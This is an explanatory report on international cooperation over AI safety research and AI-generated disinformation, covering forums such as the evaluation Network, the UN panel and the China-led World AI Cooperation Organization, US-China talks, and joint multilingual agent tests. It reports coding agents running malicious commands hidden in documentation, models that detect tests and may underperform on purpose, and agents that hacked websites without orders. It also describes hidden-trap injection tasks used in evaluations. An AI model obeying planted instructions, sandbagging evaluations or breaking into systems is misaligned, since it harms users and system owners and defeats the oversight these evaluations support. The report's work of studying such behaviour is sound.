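# International cooperation on AI safety research and AI-generated disinformation, including lower-resource countries

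## What is shared, who takes part and who is missing

Governments, public institutes and scientists in different countries work together on the dangers of advanced AI systems and on the deceptive text, images, sound and video that people make with them. Their work includes testing models jointly, writing joint scientific reports and warning one another of foreign propaganda. It also includes help for lower-resource countries, meaning those with little public money, computing power or specialist staff for AI research and response. Most of the bodies involved date from 2023 or later, and their memberships vary considerably.

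### AI safety research

AI safety researchers study how AI systems can cause harm, through error, misuse or loss of human control, and how to prevent it. Much of their effort goes into evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or how safely it behaves. In one test of coding agents, AI programs that write and run software on a user's behalf, researchers hid malicious commands in the documentation and code that widely used agents read as they work. In the worst case, the agents ran the commands in 84% of attempts. A user who asks an agent for routine help has no easy way to notice the problem. The result appears in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty experts who assess the evidence on AI for the UN.

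Evaluators have to decide whether to measure the best a model can do when a skilled person carefully prompts and tunes it (specialists call this elicitation) or how it behaves in ordinary use. Government testers agreed on that distinction in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the government-backed bodies generally called AI safety institutes. A newer difficulty is that some models can detect when they are being tested, and the UN panel warned that such a model could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities.

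Other researchers try to make models more reliable and easier to control. Some train a small classifier on a model's internal activity to predict, for instance, whether the model is being honest. An outside institute can do this only if the developer grants it deep access. Risk assessment connects findings to real-world events, sometimes through a written risk model, which is a theory of how the measured property could lead to harm. The institutes have not settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model.

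### AI-generated disinformation

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. The same content spread without that intent is misinformation. AI-generated disinformation relies on synthetic media, which is text, images, audio or video that AI made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person or event. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers posted a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 that appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. The fake was crude, the government had warned of such a video two weeks earlier, and Zelenskyy recorded a reply the same day. It seems to have fooled few people.

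The tools have since improved a great deal, and the damage no longer depends on anyone believing a particular fake. The UN panel described the liar's dividend, the advantage wrongdoers gain because the existence of deepfakes makes genuine evidence easier to deny. It also described synthetic consensus, machine-made content in such volume that it looks like broad public agreement.

Plenty of deceptive media involves no AI. A cheapfake, for example, may be real footage that someone has cut, slowed or mislabelled. Most deepfakes have little to do with politics. Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, told delegates in July 2026 that reportedly 99% of deepfake content is sexually suggestive and 96% targets women and girls, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). These figures do not measure election interference.

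### Why one country cannot handle either alone

AI models are distributed as software and can spread quickly. In *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, notes that Facebook took about ten months to reach a million users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. UNCTAD infers that a new model can affect economies before policymakers know it exists. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor how people use it or take it back. To illustrate the risk of depending on one supplier, UNCTAD cites a failure outside AI. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Microsoft-operated systems worldwide.

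Disinformation can involve more jurisdictions, because a propagandist can work in one country, use a model from another, post on a platform based in a third and target voters in a fourth. Copies of the Zelenskyy video circulated on Facebook, an American platform, and VKontakte, a Russian one, and Ukraine regulated neither company.

It may also make sense to study the two problems together, because the same few models contribute to both. According to the UN panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of the total. A developer's decision about safeguards therefore affects both how easily a coding agent does something unintended in Lagos and how readily the same model writes propaganda for someone in Manila.

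No one has properly tested those models in most languages either. People speak more than 7,000 languages. The panel cited an estimate that over 1,000 of them now have the social, digital and data foundations for inclusion in AI systems, but developers and evaluators cover only a small fraction. The gap is widest for low-resource languages, those with little machine-readable text or speech. They include Welsh, which is spoken in a rich country, and Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers. The panel reported that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in such languages than in English. A model can pass its safety tests in English and still help with a scam or a fabricated news item in a language nobody checked. Evaluators abroad may also fail to recognize a local scam. The panel's example was fraud in East Africa carried out through mobile money platforms in local languages.

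Most countries, including many advanced economies, also lack people with the expertise to assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The panel cited an assessment by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states, which found that few of 23 countries had a national strategy on disinformation. Poorer countries also lose specialists they have trained. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent moves abroad, and describe universities that lack the computers, current curricula and teachers to train replacements.

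AI safety research and work on AI-generated disinformation overlap only partly. Cheapfakes can be made without an AI model, and platforms have more control than model developers over how far a fake spreads. Governments also disagree more about which political content is deceptive than about whether an AI agent ran a malicious command. Most of the international bodies reflect these differences and deal mainly with one subject or the other, though the UN panel covers both.

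### Who has the computers

The summary of the panel's July 2026 report gives the United States 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* also describes the machines as the top 500. The figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers every qualifying machine the researchers could find in public sources, about 500 from 2019 to early 2025, and does not rank a top 500. A machine qualified if, when it began operating, it had at least 1% of the leading system's performance.

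Pilz and colleagues estimate that their collection covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025, so the machines they located in the United States make up between 7.5% and 15% of world capacity. Applying the US share of their sample to the rest of the world's capacity assumes that the sample is representative. They believe it broadly is, but grant that public reporting is uneven across companies and types of hardware. Spending also supports the estimate. The panel noted that the largest American cloud companies invest about three times as much as the rest of the world combined, although some of what they build is outside the United States. About three quarters is therefore a fair estimate of the US share of world capacity, but it is a mistake to describe it as a share of the top 500.

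Researchers anywhere can rent computing time through cloud services, so a machine's location does not show who uses it. But the supplier can cut renters off. Companies owned 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. A government that wants to study frontier models mostly has to ask a company for access. The panel wrote that even the government experts who get access primarily see the test data that developers choose to share.

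### The 118 absent countries

The panel also wrote that 118 countries, predominantly in the global South, are not engaged in major AI governance discussions. It credited the count to UNCTAD, which had taken it from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The advisory body chose seven initiatives outside the UN and counted how many each UN member state had joined. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 group of large economies, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations of the 2023 and 2024 AI summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, and 118 states had joined none. These were 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of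 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 1 of 23 in Eastern Europe, and none of the 29 in the Western group.

That is narrower than the advisory body's wording. The G7 and the G20 have closed membership, so most countries could not have joined their texts. The advisory body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and its count predates the UN bodies that now give every state a seat. The count can also overstate participation. A country that signed one summit declaration and did nothing more counts as present, so more than 118 governments may well have no working part in this cooperation. The regional pattern holds despite these qualifications.

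### The main bodies

The seven bodies below matter most for this subject. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, usually called the Network, brings together AI safety institutes and similar agencies. The G7's mechanism deals with foreign information manipulation, meaning coordinated, deceptive activity by or for a foreign state to influence public debate.

| Body | Founded | Members | What it does |
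|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | November 2024 | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US | Develops shared methods for evaluating advanced AI |
| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned November 2023 | Independent experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Summarises the science on the risks of general-purpose AI |
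| UN scientific panel | 2025 | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025; first met July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN member states; companies and civil society also attend | Discusses policy, with the panel's findings as evidence |
| AI summits | November 2023 | No fixed membership; the host invites | Produce political declarations and launch joint projects |
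| World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement signed July 2026 | 38 founding states by August 2026, none from the G7 or the EU | Plans joint projects, training and work on standards for civilian AI |
| G7 Rapid Response Mechanism | June 2018 | The G7 and the EU, with several observers | Shares findings on foreign threats to democracy and coordinates replies |

The Network has one African member, Kenya, and none from Latin America; China and India are outside it. The World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, has nearly the opposite membership. The Arabic news report *بقيادة صينية* (Arab48, 2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian states among its 29 original signatories. Members are formally equal, with one vote each in the council and a two-thirds majority deciding where consensus fails, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"),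 a commentary by Сытник, a member of the BRICS–Russia expert council. The commentary also notes that the agreement provides for no permanent, independent body of scientific experts.

The UN's bodies have the widest reach, but the consultation for the Global Dialogue showed that priorities within them differ. *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026) reports that the consultation drew more than 1,500 written submissions and that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Capacity-building means help with skills, equipment, data and institutions so that a country can do the work itself. Most other groups put safety first. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, complained that the various scientific efforts had largely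 moved in isolation and wanted the Dialogue to connect them.

The present round of cooperation began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, when the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on AI risks and commissioned the International AI Safety Report. The Seoul summit of May 2024 proposed a network of safety institutes, which was formed that November. At the Paris summit in February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final declaration. Later that year the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026), and the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel. In December the Network also dropped "safety" from its name, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, a change announced in the UK government's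 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. India hosted the next summit in February 2026. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, and the Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement on the Shanghai organisation, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Network met in Seoul the same month and completed its first guide to good practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces. A bilateral AI dialogue between the United States and China was announced on 26 September, which The Business Times' *Waico* describes as a pragmatic attempt to put guardrails on their technology war. By early November China had become the first state to ratify the Shanghai agreement,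 according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), and new co-chairs were preparing a second Global Dialogue.

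## Choosing what to study together, and with whom

Governments that want to cooperate on AI safety must choose a subject and partners, and each choice limits the other. Close allies can jointly test how much information a model can provide about nerve agents, because they already share military secrets. The United States and China are unlikely to do that, but they might agree on what counts as an AI incident.

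### Subjects that rivals can share

Safety research can strengthen a rival. For example, developers train models on human feedback to make them behave better, but the same training improves their general performance. Joint work can also expose secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which subjects carry the least risk of either, drawing on Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about American weapons.

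The researchers assessed each subject for four risks. Joint research might advance the most capable AI anywhere, a drawback for a country that hoped to be the only one to benefit. It might help a rival more than its partner, narrowing a leading country's advantage. It might reveal secrets from other fields. For example, estimating what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks requires detailed knowledge of those networks. Finally, a partner might use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

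| Subject | Advances the most capable AI | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

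Verification here means confirming a claim someone has made about an AI system, such as how much computing power a training run used. The partners can agree in advance which facts they will check, so neither learns much else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still notice how its owner protects it, and a partner could build a hidden way to fake compliance into the verification tools. To counter the second danger, Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also count watermarks and signed provenance data for AI-generated media as verification. These labelling methods, which matter for disinformation, are therefore among the easier things for rivals to develop together.

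Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a threshold of danger beyond which a developer must act. They mostly record what all parties already know, so they have the lowest ratings. Even protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft could have a common standard while each country kept its own implementation secret, as countries already do in cryptography. Protocols are politically weak because those that repeat common knowledge are easy to sign and ignore, and because governments and companies use standard-setting to favour themselves. The researchers cite Chinese success in writing telecommunications standards that suit Chinese firms, though they call such misuse the exception.

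Shared infrastructure ranges from testing software to a joint computing centre, and the risk varies with it. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, both tools for running evaluations, reveal little about either country. A shared computing centre would let partners study models too large for any of them to run alone, but a member could divert the machines to other uses. Pooling money also does not guarantee results. ITER, a fusion project funded jointly by several rival powers, is nine years behind schedule, and private start-ups are on course to overtake it.

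Whether an evaluation suits joint work depends on what the partners test. Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. Unlike tests for false or biased content, tests for biological or hacking skills need specialist knowledge that a government may want to keep to itself. Bucknall and colleagues think foreign partners would be especially useful in multilingual testing, which needs people who know each language and culture. A lower-resource country can contribute knowledge of this kind that a rich institute lacks.

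These ratings are reasoned judgements by 22 authors, none of them at a Chinese institution, and they leave out the benefits of cooperation. Cooperation on protocols, for example, may carry the least risk but do little to reduce danger. The ratings date from April 2025, and models have since become far better at hacking, so joint evaluations of hacking ability probably carry more risk now than the table shows.

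### What scientists in Singapore agreed to put first

A broader group has tried to agree on what most needs study. Singapore's government gathered more than 100 scientists, developers and officials from 13 countries on 18 and 19 May 2026, a year after a first meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The new edition, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), draws on the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities. A draft went to a steering committee of fourteen and to all participants, and was revised through several rounds of comments.

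Four members of that committee work at Tsinghua University or at institutes in Shanghai, and others are scientists from Berkeley and Montreal. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. The safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea also took part, but no contributor is listed under a US government agency. The agreement is among individuals and commits no government to anything. The method also favours points that few people dispute.

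The 2025 edition grouped research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them in use. The new one adds societal resilience, which means preparing for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. Bengio and colleagues cite the growth in incidents and the spread of open-weight models as reasons for the change, and estimate that these models are three to twelve months behind the best closed ones. They also report that new models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

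They then sort the priorities into seven policy areas:

- **Hacking:** harder tests of offensive skill, and tools that help defenders patch software faster.
- **Biological and chemical weapons:** studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA.
- **Child safety and sexual images:** filters for training data, and ways to remove a model's ability to undress people in photographs.
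- **Mental health:** tests for models that reinforce a user's harmful beliefs, and gradual release on the pattern of clinical trials.
- **AI agents in the economy:** confinement to controlled environments, and defences against hidden instructions.
- **Open-weight models:** tests in which researchers deliberately retrain a model for harm before its developer releases it.
- **Loss of control:** evaluations that still work when a model knows it is being tested, and checks on the AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI.

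Political disinformation is not among the seven. The watermarks and detection tools listed under child safety would also help against it, and the group thinks the main barrier is getting them standardised and adopted.

The document bases its case for cooperation on "areas of mutual interest". The 2025 edition describes these as findings that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. The 2026 edition describes them as work in which collaboration has minimal downside, which is a looser test because such work may also have little benefit. Both editions compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but still exchange safety information. The comparison is only partly helpful, because aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, which gives both firms a reason to cooperate that most AI developers do not yet have.

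Bengio and colleagues count certain risk evaluations among these areas and cite Bucknall's paper in support, although that paper rated evaluations as harder to share than verification or protocols. They mark only some of their priorities as suitable for sharing. Given the four risks, child safety research looks easiest to share, because the science is fairly mature and the remaining work is largely on common standards. Mental health research needs no military secrets. DNA screening works better as more countries join, but studies of how much a model helps a weapon-maker would require knowledge that governments guard. For hacking, patching tools that protect everyone are likewise easier to share than tests that describe how to attack.

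### How far the United States and China will go

American and Chinese researchers often work together. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common country of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated far less. They held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

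Presidents Trump and Xi revived the talks in 2026. At their Washington summit in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). One reason for the channel is that AI agents can break into foreign systems without anyone ordering an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents entered Chinese infrastructure, Beijing could not easily tell an accident from an attack. An investor quoted in the article said the channel's usefulness depends on how the agreement defines an incident and who is at each end. Those details belong to what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, the subject they thought safest.

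Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, expected the next round to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. After the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, he announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing time. Under such rules, the two countries seem very unlikely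 to share a computing centre.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, has made the sharpest American objection to any deal. He argued that the United States could not trust China to honour a commitment and could not verify its compliance, unlike in the nuclear contest with the Soviet Union, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is largely right about present methods, since techniques for verifying the use of AI chips are at an early stage. But the United States and the Soviet Union also lacked reliable checks on nuclear weapons at first. They developed some of them together, notably in the Joint Verification Experiment, and that work helped advance arms control agreements. Sacks's objection is therefore a better argument against signing a treaty now than against studying verification with China.

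Former US officials make a more self-interested case for safety talks, which they say give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can read the same argument, which gives them a reason to send people who will reveal little. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, propose lower-stakes talks in which technical experts exchange testing methods without binding commitments, while the two governments deal with export controls and open-source models elsewhere. This is probably the most that current politics allows, but the subjects will be difficult to keep apart because both countries build the models in question on the chips under export control.

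The United States draws a similar line with everyone else. As a member of the Network, it takes part in joint work on testing methods, but it rejects any international body with power over AI. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this position with Xi's call for open cooperation. The best argument for the American approach is that a slow or badly drafted global rule could hold back useful applications of AI along with dangerous ones. The approach's weakness is that it leaves foreign evaluators dependent on American decisions. According to the newsletter article *Tug-of-War*, the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to two of its most advanced models for everyone who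 was not a US national, and the order lasted about eighteen days. Unless it makes an exception, an order like that cuts off a partner institute's staff in the middle of their work.

### Four kinds of forum

| Forum | Speed | Technical depth | Legitimacy | Access for lower-resource countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group of capable states, such as the Network | Six months from proposal to founding | High, as members run their own tests | Weak among those outside | One African member, none from Latin America |
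| Universal UN body | About two years from proposal to the scientific panel's first report | Good at reviewing evidence; does not test models | Strongest, as every state can join the Global Dialogue | A seat by right, if the country can staff it |
| Regional group | Varies; quicker where a secretariat exists | Uneven, but strong on local languages and uses | Strong within the region | Good, if some member can pay |
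| China-led World AI Cooperation Organization | One year from proposal to signature | One leading developer, no permanent scientific body | One vote each, but no G7 or EU member | A founding vote and offers of training |

A small group can begin quickly because few governments have to agree and its members already have staff who know how to examine a frontier model. Members can also share sensitive results with less fear of a leak. Later work can still be slow, and the Network took another twenty months after its founding to complete its first guide to good practice. The more serious objection is the group's limited coverage. China is outside the Network and is promoting cheap, open models worldwide. The group's members can download and test those models, but they have no working relationship with the companies that make them. The ten members also don't speak most of the languages in which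 people use AI, so a government elsewhere can fairly wonder whether the group's tests apply to its citizens.

The UN addresses the objection about coverage because it is the one place where the United States and China sit with the countries missing from most other discussions. A finding that many governments helped commission is also harder to dismiss as foreign propaganda. But including every country slows the work and makes the agenda less focused. Contributors to the Global Dialogue already disagree about priorities, and a forum that tries to satisfy everyone may never run an experiment. Formal equality also doesn't guarantee equal participation, since a ministry with two AI specialists may have nothing to contribute to a technical discussion.

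Regional groups are a sensible middle course where neighbours share languages, mobile payment systems and scams. One evaluation centre could serve several governments that could not each afford their own. However, pooling does not create expertise that no member has, and a poor region may end up relying on an outside sponsor. CNA's *US-China AI race* describes how the United States offers Southeast Asian governments financial and technical support to use American AI in public services, while China courts the same region. A region that gets its equipment and training from one power will find it awkward to publish unflattering tests of that power's models.

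China has responded with the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed at its annual AI conference in 2025. No country formally announced that it was joining until 29 signed the agreement in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The first signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Venezuela. Xinhua reports that the agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and that the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. The next day Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also called for AI to remain under human control and opposed stretching the idea of national security to cover AI, a clear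 reference to American export controls.

The organisation's appeal to countries such as Kenya and Indonesia is easy to understand. The Western-led groups mostly did not invite lower-resource countries, whereas this one gives them a founding vote, training and a link to a country that publishes powerful models for free. Its critics point first to the countries that have not joined. *Tug-of-War* compares the organisation's membership with that of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI and had 24 members by August. Nothing formally prevents a country from joining both, but only Kazakhstan had done so. A person familiar with the American position took this as a sign that most Pax Silica countries had declined to back China's project. That is weak evidence, since many governments may simply have been waiting.

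A better objection is that China is the only member that produces many leading models, so without a permanent scientific body the other members would have to rely on Chinese expertise to judge Chinese systems. Open-weight models reduce the problem, but the organisation has no obvious way to examine a closed model if its developer refuses. Training places may in time give members some of the necessary skills, depending on what the courses teach, but a course in using Chinese products would not prepare anyone to test them.

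### A new institution or a network of institutes

None of these forums can compel a company to submit a model for testing. In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, called for stronger controls on frontier models, including mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting. They also proposed exploring a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. The strongest reason to create one is speed in an emergency. Without it, if a developer announced a model that could design a pathogen, governments would have to work out whom to call, and under what rules, when the danger was already present. Creating one would be difficult because most leading models come from American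 and Chinese companies, and Trump has ruled out international regulation.

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, accepts the call for testing but doubts the need for a new central body. His model is the Internet, which no single organisation runs. One body develops technical standards, regional registries hand out number resources, and another organisation coordinates the critical identifiers. Internet security also developed piecemeal. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, the response was fragmented. Countries, companies and universities then built their own incident-response teams, and in 1990 some of them founded FIRST, a forum for exchanging information.

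Komaitis would do the same with AI safety institutes. Each country would build the expertise it needs for its own languages and public services, and common standards would make a test in London comparable with one in Nairobi. He also wants institutes to be able to earn accreditation showing that they are fit to handle frontier systems, and those that qualified to get controlled access to the models. This plan would give lower-resource countries work of their own, and it would continue if one government withdrew.

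The Internet comparison has a serious flaw, part of which Komaitis concedes when he writes that AI is far more concentrated. Incident-response teams controlled the networks they defended and could repair them, but an evaluation institute in Nairobi has no control over a closed American model. Accreditation won't get the institute access unless its own government or the developer's can require it. A network of institutes also has no one responsible for convening governments in a crisis. The two plans are partly compatible, because distributed institutes could do the testing while a small standing office kept the list of thresholds and the contact details. They still differ on whether that office should also have the authority to verify compliance, which depends more on the major powers than on the institution's design.

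### Signs of a poor choice

Overlap is easiest to see among the international bodies. The China-led organisation, the UN's Dialogue and the AI summits all discuss rules for AI and help for poorer countries, and the institution that Finland and Norway have in mind would set standards alongside the Network's work on testing methods. Some overlap is useful, because a second forum can continue when politics blocks the first. But it is hard on small foreign ministries, which have to send the same official to every forum or miss some, while rich ones can send different people to each.

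Joint statements with no joint work behind them are harder to recognise as a problem, because signing a declaration looks like progress. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which governments endorse a goal and pursue it independently, from collaboration, in which they work together. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU coordinated when they signed a statement on AI at Seoul in 2024, while British and American institutes collaborated when they tested the same model. Coordination is useful, particularly between governments that have barely spoken, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues in its full title for giving Washington and Beijing "a habit of talking". It becomes a problem when governments sign a second and third statement without having exchanged a test, a dataset or a definition.

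Some members join and then do nothing. The China-led organisation waited almost four months for its first ratification, but slow ratification is normal for treaties and may mean little. It would be more worrying if the host were still supplying all the staff, money and models a year or two later. Founders can lower that risk by asking each member at the start for a specific contribution. For a lower-resource country, this might be a set of test questions in its own languages or two trained people for a joint exercise.

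## Testing the same model in several countries

Members of the Network have run three joint exercises in which people in several countries put the same AI models through the same tests and compared the results. A government can rely on another country's evaluation only if its own institute would have reached much the same answer. The exercises mainly tested whether institutes do agree and, where they don't, why their results differ.

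The Network held its founding meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. In the weeks before it, staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot exercise so that members would have results to discuss (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The second exercise covered safeguards in ten languages and ran until February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The Network published the third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The second and third exercises also used judge models, which are AI models that grade another model's answers in place of a person.

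| Exercise | Subject | Models | Who ran the models | Who else took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions in 14 languages | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore | Other members gave comments |
| Second, to February 2025 | Whether safeguards hold in 10 languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), plus one judge | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated some tests | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK |
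| Third, published July 2025 | Whether agents leak data or assist fraud in 9 languages; how well agents hack | Two as agents and two as judges; two others for hacking | Singapore for leaks and fraud; UK, EU and Australia for hacking | Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |

### Who took part

The United States helped run the pilot but is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names nine Network members for the second exercise, and the same nine took part in the third. The Network's only published results that include both American figures and other countries' therefore come from academic tests in 2024.

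The American institute stayed in the Network, though. Testers in the third exercise used its version of a set of hacking tasks. It also hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, according to a notice from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). In the notice, the center promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

The Network confirmed its new name at that meeting. The UK government attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name is arguably more accurate, since the exercises had studied measurement more than safety, but it also suited a US administration that had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name. The American institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first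 AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

Members can contribute without a large institute. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists five outside research groups that Australia drew on for the third exercise, including a national science agency's data unit, a university institute and a small security firm. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, translated the tests into Kiswahili and graded the answers. Singapore ran the models for everyone, which spared the smaller members most of the computing.

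### Agreeing on the question

Testers first have to decide what they want to learn, or they can easily end up with a score that is no use to anyone. In the pilot, they wanted to know whether three institutes would get the same score, so it hardly mattered that leading models had already nearly mastered the maths and reading tests. In the second exercise, they wanted to know whether safeguards hold outside English, whether a model that refuses is still helpful, and whether a judge model can grade reliably.

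They also need a definition of success, which was harder to write for agents than for chatbots. In the second exercise, graders accepted an answer if it did not enable or encourage harm, whether or not the model refused. The third exercise gave agents three kinds of task:

- **Harmful requests.** The agent passed only by refusing outright.
- **Harmless requests with a hidden trap.** A file or web page that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction, and the agent passed by ignoring it and not refusing the real task.
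- **Harmless but vague requests.** The user might, for example, ask the agent to write to someone who shares a name with another contact. The agent passed by asking for details or by finishing safely.

An agent failed a harmless request if it refused the task, and failed a vague one if it could not work its tools. Seah and colleagues report that about 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in this kind of tool failure. Their pass rate of about 40% in English therefore does not mean that the agents did something dangerous in the other 60% of tasks. The French team concluded that a single pass rate across such different tasks is extremely difficult to interpret, and recommended reporting each kind separately. That advice seems right, although most ministers will remember a headline figure.

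### Choosing models and tests

The pilot and the second exercise used only open-weight models, so each institute could test the same copy without a company's permission, and the model could not change partway through. The third exercise added closed models, one as an agent and one as a judge. Vij and colleagues name their two models but do not reveal which scores belong to which, because they wanted to compare methods, not rank companies.

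All the named models came out in 2024, and the unnamed ones in the third exercise date from July 2025 at the latest. Developers have since far surpassed these models, so the scores don't show how safe current products are. They are still useful as evidence about testing, because a mistranslated question misleads an evaluator whichever model is being tested.

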